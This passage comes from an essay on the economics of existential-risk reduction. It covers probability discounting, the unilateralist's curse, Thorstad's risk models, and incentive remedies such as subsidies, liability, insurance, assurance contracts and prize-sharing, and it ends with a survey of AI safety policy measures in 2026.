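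Kosonen replies with a case in which an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless a defence system stops it. There are a million systems, each with a one in 100,000 chance of stopping the asteroid, and each costs $1,000 to fire. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.99%, and the total cost is $1 billion.

An operator who ignores chances below one in 10,000 reasons that the asteroid will hit or miss whatever she does, so firing would only waste $1,000. Every operator reasons the same way, so nobody fires and everyone dies, even though the first shot alone would be worth $800 billion to everyone together. The operators are not free-riding, because each could value all eight billion lives as much as her own and still refuse to fire.

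Kosonen proposes asking whether the group, rather than the individual, has more than a negligible chance of making a difference. The million operators clearly do. She estimates that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the chance of extinction by at least one in 100,000, so the donor should count her share of that reduction. Kosonen considers this estimate conservative, which matters because one in 100,000 is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's.

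She offers several justifications for reasoning as a group. One is that people should follow the rules that would have the best consequences if everyone accepted them. Another comes from evidential decision theory, in which people treat their own choices as evidence of what similar people will choose. If one operator's decision to fire makes it likely that thousands of others will fire too, then on this view the operator should weigh the effects of all those shots.

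A commenter on *Summary* objected that someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to consider the group's chance, because she can choose only among her own options and does not control whether the other operators fire. Kosonen anticipates this objection by arguing that discounting fails in either case. If people should reason as a group, discounting does not excuse the donor from contributing. If they should not, discounting leads groups of well-meaning people to disaster, which is a reason to reject it. The second case did not persuade the commenter, because a person cannot choose the rule that everyone else follows.

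Discounting tiny probabilities also makes everyday precautions hard to justify. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it hard to think of a view that undermines the usual arguments for long-term projects without also undermining those for voting, wearing a seatbelt or building safer nuclear reactors. The chance that a seatbelt saves a driver's life on any one short drive is tiny, so a driver who ignored that chance each time would never wear one.

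*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post that defends discounting, suggests grouping similar outcomes before comparing them with the threshold. A driver could then consider all her trips together, which solves the seatbelt problem. But grouping protects the world from the asteroid only if people also group their own chances with other people's, and doing that brings back the commenter's objection.

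Discounting discourages small contributors much more than large ones. The government measures that Shulman and Thornley propose would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least one in a thousand, which is above all of these thresholds. If 330 million voluntary donors funded the same measures, each would have about a one in 330 billion chance of making the difference.

### Wanting to be the one who makes the difference

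Some altruists care more about how much they themselves improve things than about how well things go. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) distinguish this motive from benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to be better. In one of their examples, Abdullah and Jacinta both see a drowning child, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to help, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who saves the child.

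Wanting credit for reducing existential risk could similarly waste effort. When only the best single effort counts, a second team may still prefer building its own asteroid spacecraft to sending money to the first team. In the hundred-country model, someone who only wants the world to be safe doesn't care who gives a dollar, while someone who also wants credit would rather give it themselves.

Jacinta could avoid her mistake by comparing outcomes with and without her help. But even this comparison can produce odd wishes. Greaves and colleagues describe Jon, who joins a rescue after a landslide. In a severe disaster, his help saves six extra people and 14 still die. In a mild one, it saves two and one still dies. If Jon wants to make the biggest difference, he hopes the disaster is severe. His wish is harmless as long as he can't affect the landslide, since he helps in either case.

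The desire to make a difference does more harm when people are also cautious. Suppose 10,000 donors can each either save one life for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 200 lives. A donor who dreads making no difference takes the certain option. If all of them do, they save 10,000 lives, whereas if they all took the chance, they would save 20,000 on average and almost certainly more than 10,000. Each donor's caution about their own contribution therefore almost certainly leads to a worse result for the group, which Greaves and colleagues call collective defeat.

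Extinction is a single event, so donors' chances of saving lives by preventing it are not independent. If each of the 10,000 donors could lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, together they would lower it by one in 100,000. That would save 80,000 living people on average, but would most likely save nobody. A cautious group might therefore prefer to save 10,000 lives for certain.

As with the self-interested worker, whether caution favours the certain option depends on what donors are cautious about. Greaves and colleagues say that many people cite risk aversion to explain why they fund poverty relief instead of existential risk reduction, even when reducing existential risk has the higher expected value. They argue that this explanation makes sense only if people are averse to risk in the difference they themselves make. Someone who is cautious about the state of the world would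 count extinction among the outcomes she most wants to avoid.

Greaves and colleagues do not claim that wanting to make a difference is always wrong. People who maximise the expected size of the difference they make cause no collective defeat, since an act that adds more expected value to the world also makes a larger expected difference. They also consider whether people might reasonably want to make a difference because it gives their lives meaning. This is a private reason, and an effort that satisfies it may differ from the one that would do the most good.

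### When the most optimistic altruist decides

Altruists can also do too much. Suppose ten research groups are each considering whether to publish a method for making a virus more contagious, because they hope it will help vaccine makers prepare. In fact publication would do more harm than good. Each group has a 10% chance of misjudging this, and one publication is enough to make the method public. The chance that at least one group publishes is

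1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Suppose ten well-meaning groups can each act alone, and each is right nine times out of ten about whether to act. The most optimistic group then decides for everybody. When acting would be a mistake, the chance that at least one group acts anyway is 65% if their errors are independent. With two groups it would be 19%, and with fifty it would be 99.5%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. The danger is smaller when the groups tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if all ten relied on a single report that had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance would fall to 10%.

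Some acts meant to reduce the risk of extinction raise it instead, so they don't count as effort in the sense used here. Altruism makes this mistake more likely. A self-interested scientist would gain almost nothing from better vaccine preparation and might not bother to publish research that would improve it. An altruist who counts billions of lives will publish if she thinks the benefit even slightly exceeds the harm. AI developers who each believe they are safer than their rivals face a similar temptation to race for everyone's sake.

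Some measures against existential risk could easily fall into this category. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) notes that some of the people most worried about existential risk oppose research on deflecting asteroids. Military and mining users could apply the same technology, and would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. If ten space agencies disagreed about whether to develop the technology, the most confident one could settle the matter for all of them by developing it.

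The groups could reduce the danger by voting. If at least six of the ten had to approve, independent errors would lead to publication only about 0.015% of the time. Giving each group a veto would go too far, because a single mistaken group could then stop a useful act. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, at least one would block it 65% of the time.

A group that cannot arrange a vote can still learn from other groups' inaction. Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or harmful, and three groups each judge it correctly nine times out of ten. If one group favours the act but knows that the other two considered it and judged it harmful, the chance that it is good is only 10%.

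But the others may be inactive only because each is leaving the task to somebody else, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The group therefore needs to find out why they have not acted, which is easier when its members can talk to each other.

### Paid effort

Calculations of private effort usually assume that people bear the cost of their own effort. But many people who work on existential risk are paid for it, and some gain status among their colleagues. If a charity replaces the full $50,000 that a worker would give up, she loses no money by accepting, whatever her chance of success.

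Altruistic motives can correct the shortfall or overshoot it. If the year of work has a one in a billion chance of success, it is worth far more to everyone together than the salary, but at one in ten trillion it is worth less. She might still accept the job at those lower odds. Her effort would then be above the social optimum, because society would lose the $50,000 worth of other work she would have done.

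The result depends on how well the charity judges a worker's chance of success. The charity can learn little about this from experience, because extinction will probably not happen this year whether or not she is good at her job. Her status is no more reliable a guide, because colleagues can reward only what they see. A conference talk may do more for her reputation than an hour spent replacing an air filter, even if the filter does more for everyone's safety.

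A field can overpay for ineffective work while underfunding effective work. If half of a $100 billion budget goes to projects that achieve nothing, effective effort is only $50 billion. A critic who thinks the field gets too much money for what it does and an advocate who wants more spending on safety could both be right.

### When high risk continues

So far an altruist's stake has been larger when she counts more people, including people not yet born. David Thorstad argues that the future may be worth much less than many altruists think, and that it is worth least to those who think the danger is greatest. In a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, every century of human life has the same value, h, and humanity has the same chance r of dying out in each century. The expected value of the future is

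h · (1 − r) / r

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone lowers this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f·r. Survival is worth h/r, because humanity then gets this century and an average of 1/r − 1 more. The effort is therefore worth

f · r · (h / r) = f · h

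The value of reducing this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and even eliminating it is worth only one century. A higher risk leaves more to remove now, but it also makes humanity more likely to die out soon afterwards.

A higher continuing risk, r, reduces the value of a fixed-size cut even more. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 50 years if r is 0.2%, but only six months if r is 20%.

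Assuming that the value of each century grows over time makes reducing risk more valuable, but mostly for people who already think risk is low. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in this century's risk, as multiples of the present century's value.

| Risk per century | Constant value | Value grows in proportion to time | Value grows with the square of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
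| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |

Longer-lasting measures are also worth less than one might expect. If existential risk is 20% per century, an institution that permanently lowered it to 18% would be worth only five ninths of a century. The forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* agrees with Thorstad and predicts that the effect of reducing near-term risk will fade quickly. It compares this work with global health programmes, whose measurable effects last for years or decades.

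Dangers that a measure does not address also reduce its value. Thorstad's 2023 paper re-examines an estimate of the cost of protecting humanity from biological threats. In the most favourable of three models, a $250 billion programme cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% per century and assumes that the programme lowers biological risk only in this century. These changes raise the cost to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes. Most governments would still consider that good value, so his correction weakens the claim that such a programme beats all others more than the claim that it is worth funding.

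### Whether the danger will pass

A common answer to Thorstad is that we live in a time of perils, in which risk is high for a few centuries and then falls to a very low level. He agrees that this would make survival now much more valuable. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 16 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, about eight if it lasts five, and less than half a century if it lasts twenty. If the later risk is 1%, the cut is worth less than two centuries even if the dangerous period lasts only two.

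Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. One hope is that spreading to other planets will reduce it. Doing so would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for total existential risk. Most of the danger in such estimates comes from human technology, which settlers would take with them.

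Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes an economic reason for optimism. As people get richer, further consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a society that allocates its resources optimally moves labour into safety and drives the risk down. Thorstad replies that safety is a global public good, which countries are likely to undersupply. He also doubts that consumption is the main source of danger. If countries undersupply safety in the future, effort today is worth less, because people who survive this century would depend on later generations to protect what they had saved.

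Those generations would have to keep the risk low for a very long time. If the present generation runs a 10% risk and humanity wants an average risk of one in a million per century, about 100,000 later centuries would have to pass with no risk at all. The present generation cannot monitor or punish later generations.

Uncertainty about the future weakens Thorstad's conclusion considerably. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% after this century. Survival is worth five centuries in the first case and 10,000 in the second, or about 1,000 on average. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 20 centuries, two hundred times as much as in the simple model. A moderate chance that the danger will pass is therefore enough to make the cut much more valuable to an altruist, who does not have to rely on a chance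 so small that she might discount it.

Reducing existential risk doesn't have to be worth an astronomical amount to be better than other ways of helping. Kosonen calculates that a gift to AI safety creates or saves more lives than the same gift to a malaria charity if humanity can expect to last at least 265 more years, and it can expect more than 400 if the risk stays at 20% per century. She assumes that $1 billion would lower the risk from AI by at least 1%, and the comparison would change if the money achieved much less.

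Thorstad's argument affects the social optimum but barely changes a self-interested person's decision, since she will not live to see the later centuries. In the hundred-country example, let h be $1,000 trillion, the value that living people together place on their own survival, and keep this century's risk at 10%. The social optimum is $1,382 billion if the risk in later centuries is 0.1%, but falls to $921 billion if the later risk is 10%, because the future that people are protecting is worth less.

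The private optimum is $230 billion in both cases, so the shortfall shrinks from $1,151 billion to $691 billion. It cannot disappear this way, because even if humanity were certain to die out next century, the people alive today would still have their own lives to protect, and the social optimum would be $691 billion.

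## What could bring private effort closer to the social optimum

A self-interested actor weighs the burden of effort against its own stake in the outcome, multiplied by the chance that its effort decides that outcome. In a race, it also considers the prize a rival might win. A remedy has to change at least one of these factors.

### Paying for part of the effort

In the hundred-country example, a country stops spending once another dollar would bring it less than a dollar of benefit. If a common fund refunds half of what each country spends, the countries continue until another dollar brings the country spending it 50 cents of benefit. Total spending rises from $230 billion to $300 billion, and the risk falls from 1% to 0.5%. The fund pays $150 billion of this. If it had spent the $150 billion on safety directly, the countries would have cut their own spending by the same amount and the risk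 would have stayed at 1%.

A 99% refund would bring spending to the social optimum of $691 billion. Each country would then pay one cent of the last dollar it spends, which equals its own benefit from that dollar. But whoever sets the refund has to know how much the other countries benefit.

Quadratic financing works out the subsidy from the contributions themselves. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) recommends it for research on AI safety. Research projects would compete for contributions from AI developers, and public money from fees would top up each project according to what it attracted. In the standard formula, a project that receives contributions c₁ to cₙ gets a total of

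(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Under the formula, if a hundred countries each give $69 million, the project gets $691 billion, a hundred times what they gave. An extra dollar from any country adds about $100 to the total, so each has a reason to keep giving until spending reaches the social optimum. But the formula includes only the benefits to contributors, so if only developers contribute, it leaves out what the research is worth to everyone else. A donor can also cheat by splitting $100 among a hundred false names, which raises the project's total from $100 to $10,000.

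Somebody also has to pay for the subsidy. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that no system of taxes and rewards can always produce the socially optimal effort while keeping participation voluntary and balancing its budget. This is because people who stay out still benefit from the added safety.

The hundred countries face this problem. If one left a scheme that paid for the social optimum, the other 99 would still find it worthwhile to spend about $690 billion. The country that left would save $6.9 billion, and its expected loss would rise by only $10 million. No country would therefore willingly pay more than $10 million to stay in, and a voluntary scheme could raise only about $1 billion of the $691 billion it needs. No authority can compel all governments to pay the way a government can compel its own citizens.

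### Charging for danger in advance

A tax equal to the expected harm to others makes a self-interested person take that harm into account. The scientist in the earlier example would earn $200,000 from an experiment with a one in a million chance of causing extinction. The expected harm to everyone else is $80 billion, so a tax of that size would stop him. If the chance were one in a trillion, the tax would be $80,000, and he would go ahead and keep $120,000. That is also the best result for everyone together, and a ban would have prevented it.

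The authority collects the tax before the experiment, so the tax works even if nobody would survive a disaster. But to set the tax, the authority has to estimate a tiny probability. If it estimated one in a hundred billion when the true probability was one in a trillion, it would charge $800,000 and stop a worthwhile experiment.

### Liability for near misses

Courts don't have to estimate the danger in advance if they only make people pay for harm that has already happened. This doesn't help against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a forum summary of a law article, adds that even a survivable disaster could bankrupt the company responsible. An article in Noema explains that such a company has no financial reason to avoid doing more damage. A developer worth $1 trillion loses the same amount whether its system causes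 $1 trillion of damage or $50 trillion.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, after survivable accidents that point to the risk of a disaster for which no court could collect. Suppose a careless practice has a 1% chance of causing a survivable accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion. If courts add $100 billion to the damages for the survivable accident, the developer faces that same expected cost, because it has a 1% chance of paying the $100 billion.

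This works less well for extinction because a developer can't pay more than it owns. If everyone's survival is worth $80,000 trillion, courts can recover the full expected harm from a developer worth $1 trillion only if survivable accidents are at least 80,000 times as likely as extinction. Smaller damages can still persuade a developer to take a precaution if the expected penalty for skipping it exceeds its cost.

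American law would have to change first. Victims currently have to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care, and reasonable care doesn't include deciding not to build the system. Courts could remove this obstacle by treating advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. But punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and courts have never based them on harm that might have happened but didn't. According to the forum summary, legislation is the more likely route. It could also let developers know the penalties in advance, while courts have to wait for a case.

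Developers might respond by preventing the small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. Weil's proposal therefore limits punitive damages to cases where the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. In a comment under the summary, its author concedes that the approach would work poorly if developers expect few warning accidents.

That concession matters in a dispute about how much to rely on the courts. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees with three scholars who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. His case is strong for disasters that give some warning, but liability can't serve even that limited purpose for an extinction that comes without warning.

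*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* points out that many victims already have health insurance, so liability without proof of carelessness would make them pay for the same protection again through higher prices. This objection is weaker for catastrophes, which would far exceed what ordinary policies cover.

An article in Lawfare proposes making the leading AI companies jointly liable for damage that the responsible company can't pay for. Each would then have a reason to monitor the others. But joint liability would do less to slow a race. A company would owe its share of the uncovered damage whether it or a rival deployed the dangerous system, so that share doesn't affect its decision to deploy first, just as the ruin cost doesn't in Tan's model.

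### Capital posted before deployment

Tan proposes a penalty that falls only on the company that deploys. Before deploying, the company would have to place capital with an independent custodian, and it would get the money back only if the deployment was safe. In the earlier example, where ruin would cost each of two actors 1,000, the required deposit is 2,000. This deposit raises the threshold for racing from 11 to the social threshold of 233.

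The deposit must be twice the cost of ruin to each actor because two actors would suffer it. If a hundred actors would suffer it, the deposit would have to be a hundred times that cost. Tan admits that even twice the cost of global ruin is more than any company or country could post. A smaller deposit still helps a little. A deposit of 100 raises the threshold for racing from 11 to 22.

Tan says a developer forfeits the capital it deposited whenever it deploys without an independent safety certificate, but his formula charges the penalty only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. If unsafe AGI would cause extinction, the penalty in the formula deters nobody, because the owners would not be alive to bear the loss. If an uncertified developer were certain to lose its deposit, 200 would be enough to raise the threshold to 233. That equals the expected ruin cost to both actors, so the deposit would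 work like the tax on the scientist.

### When insurers improve safety

If a developer can't afford the damage it might cause, compulsory insurance can make it pay for the risk through yearly premiums. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $300 million precaution would halve that chance. Without insurance, the precaution saves the developer only $100 million on average, because the developer can't lose more than $20 billion. With full insurance at a fair price, the precaution cuts the premium from $1 billion to $500 million, so it saves more than it costs.

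This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium stays at $1 billion and the developer saves nothing by being careful. The developer may then drop even a $50 million precaution that it would have taken without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers reduce harm when their efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.) Insurers have the most potential to reduce harm from rare, severe accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers who might be hurt already push companies to make safer products, but outsiders have no such influence. Insurers have sometimes funded safety research and enforced strict standards, but they have also underpriced risks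 to win business and encouraged superficial compliance.

Developers have little reason to buy insurance against damages they could never pay, so Trout recommends making it compulsory. The requirement would cover only catastrophic risks and encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly. A developer couldn't satisfy it by insuring itself through a subsidiary.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) prefers insurers to safety auditors whom the developers choose and pay. An auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis, whereas an insurer loses money if it underestimates the danger. Car insurers fund crash-prevention ratings for this reason, and in 1894 fire insurers backed a new American testing laboratory that later became Underwriters Laboratories.

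But an insurer can go bankrupt too, so it has little reason to charge for disasters that would cost far more than it could pay. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks and wants public oversight of those. He also suggests that governments share the largest losses, as the United States does for terrorism. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These would bring in more capital, but investors would demand no extra interest for the risk of extinction, since they would die whether or not they held the bond.

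Insurance can therefore reduce existential risk only indirectly, through precautions that also prevent smaller disasters. Weil thinks many precautions do this, including protecting AI models from theft and monitoring AI systems more closely. Compulsory cover also needs willing insurers, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that they are pulling back.

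### Pledges that bind only if others join

An assurance contract is a promise to contribute only if enough others promise too. Signers lose nothing if the others refuse, and the contract can make each contribution pivotal.

Suppose ten laboratories could buy a shared system for detecting leaks. It costs $10 million and is worth $3 million to each of them. The director of one laboratory thinks there is a one in four chance that the other nine will each pay $1 million. If she pays without any conditions, and can't get her money back if the project fails, her expected payoff in millions is

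0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

If she signs a pledge that binds only if all ten sign, it is

0.25 × (3 − 1) = +0.5

She has the same doubts about the others in both cases, but the pledge turns an expected loss of $250,000 into an expected gain of $500,000.

A contract that takes effect without everyone's signature brings back free-riding. If the system cost $8 million and eight signatures were enough, a party would do better to stay out whenever eight others signed. Requiring everyone's signature removes this incentive but gives each party a veto. If each party independently signs with 95% probability, all of them sign about 60% of the time when there are ten parties and 0.6% of the time when there are a hundred.

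An organiser can make signing more attractive by promising a small payment to everyone who signed if the contract fails. Then even someone who expects the others to refuse has a reason to sign. But the organiser must be able to afford the payments.

The hundred countries could use conditional pledges even though their safety improves gradually. Once they had spent $230 billion, each could promise another dollar if the other 99 did the same. Each would pay $1 and get $100 worth of safety. They could repeat this until their spending reached $691 billion, when each country would get exactly $1 worth of safety for another $1.

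A treaty with an entry threshold works similarly, because it takes effect only once enough countries have ratified it. If a treaty among the hundred countries also lapsed whenever one left, leaving would cost a country about $94 billion instead of saving it $6.9 billion. But the other 99 would also lose by letting the treaty lapse, so a country that expected them to carry on without it could still leave.

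The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how demanding an entry threshold can be. It takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. It opened for signature in 1996 and was still not in force 25 years later.

### Sharing the winner's prize

A developer has less reason to deploy first if it will get part of the prize even when a rival wins. In a windfall clause, developers agree in advance to share extraordinary profits from AI. Tan calculates what share S the loser must get to stop actors from racing when the prize is below the social threshold:

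S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

Here π is the chance of safety (90% in the example), D is each actor's loss from ruin (1,000), and I is the investment (10), so S is 100/210, or about 48%.

| Loser's share of the prize | An actor would rather lead than follow if the prize exceeds | It expects to gain by deploying, if its rival holds back, when the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 122 |
| 25% | 22 | 163 |
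| 40% | 56 | 204 |
| 48% | 233 | 233 |
| 50% | No prize is large enough | 244 |

Most of the effect comes from the last few percentage points below 50%. With a 40% share, actors would still race at prizes between 56 and 204, even though the winner would expect to lose by deploying. At 50%, each would rather let the other pay for the investment, so both might wait even when deployment was worthwhile.

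Prize-sharing and posted capital are both easier to achieve when combined. Under Tan's formulas, giving the loser 40% of the prize cuts the capital required from 2,000 to 320.

Sharing the prize does more to discourage racing when the rival receives the money. If the winner gave 48% of the prize to the world and almost none of that reached its rival, the threshold for racing would rise only from 11 to 21, so a promise to benefit humanity would do little to reassure a competitor.

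The winner must also keep its promise after winning. A court could enforce a profit-sharing contract between two companies if the winner remained subject to the law. A country that gained decisive military power could ignore a treaty, and it's hard to see how it could share military dominance at all.

### Rewards after the danger has passed

People could also promise that, once the danger is over, they will reward those who reduced existential risk. A prize only for the person whose work turned out to be pivotal would have to be about $50 trillion, but a reward for useful work, pivotal or not, could be much smaller.

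The worker who gives up $50,000 would need a reward of about $100,000 in 20 years to break even, if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and she discounts money by 3% a year. If she also thinks there is only a one in ten chance that anyone will keep the promise, she would need about $1 million.

Such rewards offer a rare way for people not yet born to pay for their own protection. But once the danger has passed, those people gain nothing by paying for work already done, unless they want to encourage similar work against later dangers. People alive today could make the promise credible by putting the money in a trust now, but then they would be paying instead of future generations.

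Rewards can also encourage reckless projects. If a project is equally likely to save humanity or destroy it, its backers would collect the reward if it succeeded, but nobody would be left to penalize them if it failed. Whoever pays the reward would have to consider how dangerous the project looked at the start, as well as how it turned out.

### Rules and agreements in 2026

Recent AI policies rely mostly on rules and audits, and they change developers' payoffs less than the remedies above would.

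From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules even if no disaster follows, which avoids the main weakness of liability. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which could persuade it to carry out a $100 million safety evaluation but not to give up a lead worth $20 billion.

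Connecticut passed an AI law in spring 2026 that sets up a trial of private safety verifiers. According to Weil, the state may approve up to five, and their certificates would help developers in court without fully protecting them from lawsuits. A developer therefore benefits from certification, but a lenient verifier could lower the developer's expected liability without making its AI any safer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers.

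The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed it with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the safeguards, hire outside auditors and have a board committee at each company oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method.

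The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies set their first deadlines in December 2026. They agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aimed to have their board committees review compliance by that date.

| Measure | Status | What it changes for a developer |
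|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with fines from August 2026 | Makes breaking the rules more expensive |
| Connecticut's trial of verifiers | Law passed in spring 2026 | Lowers expected liability for certified developers |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Would require audits, which make poor safeguards harder to hide |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | Adds some cost to reputation if a company breaks its promises |

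None of these measures shares the winner's prize or makes a developer pay for the full risk it imposes on others. The accord may help most by building trust. If outside auditors show that a company is keeping its promises, its rivals have less reason to fear that they will lose the race by holding back. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, which is the conflict of interest that Weil warns about, and foreign competitors have not signed the accord.

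### When people disagree about the danger

People who would reject a tax because they see no danger may still accept a penalty that applies only if something goes wrong. If the penalty for a near miss is $100 billion, a developer who thinks the chance of one is 1 in 100,000 expects to pay $1 million. A voter who thinks the chance is 1% expects the developer to pay $1 billion. Both can support the penalty because it seems cheap to the developer and severe to the voter.

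For the same reason, the penalty barely deters the developers who most need deterring. A developer who expects to pay only $1 million won't spend $10 million on a precaution. Compulsory insurance helps because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the danger rather than the developer's. But a developer who thinks the insurer is exaggerating the danger will oppose a law that makes insurance compulsory.

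People who disagree about extinction risk can more easily agree on measures that are worthwhile for other reasons. Someone who considers extinction by AI impossible may still want developers to stop their systems from hacking hospitals, and some safeguards would reduce both dangers. This approach leaves out any precaution that helps only against extinction.

### When the regulator is wrong

A regulator may also misjudge the social optimum. In the hundred-country example, the combined cost of safety spending and expected losses is about $791 billion at the optimum and $10,230 billion under private provision. Requiring twice the optimal spending raises the optimum's combined cost to $1,382 billion, while requiring half raises it to about $3,500 billion, so requiring too little is the more expensive mistake. The regulator would have to require almost 15 times the optimal amount before the countries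 would be better off without regulation.

This assumes that the initial risk is 10%. If it were 0.001%, the socially optimal spending would be zero, and a regulator who demanded $691 billion would waste nearly all of it. But if these were the only two possibilities, demanding $691 billion would still be better than letting the countries choose their own spending, as long as the 10% figure had at least a 7% chance of being correct.

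Tan argues that it may be wise to overshoot the socially optimal level of restraint, because a delay in deploying AGI only postpones or forgoes gains, while ruin is permanent. But the loss from a delay is also permanent for people who would die of a disease that the technology could have cured.

Bova and colleagues find a similar problem in markets where AI companies must hire private regulators. If the risk is low and skipping precautions saves a lot of time, these markets slow development more than is socially optimal. But under uncertainty, the same model shows these markets balancing safety against over-regulation better than direct government regulation does.

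The result depends on how the government pays these regulators. If it pays a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, the best regulators would earn few bounties, because companies behave safely when they know a regulator is good at catching them. Those regulators would then have little reason to keep investing in better tests. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money only if they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected. The government must then be able to discover what they missed, so it still needs experts of its own.
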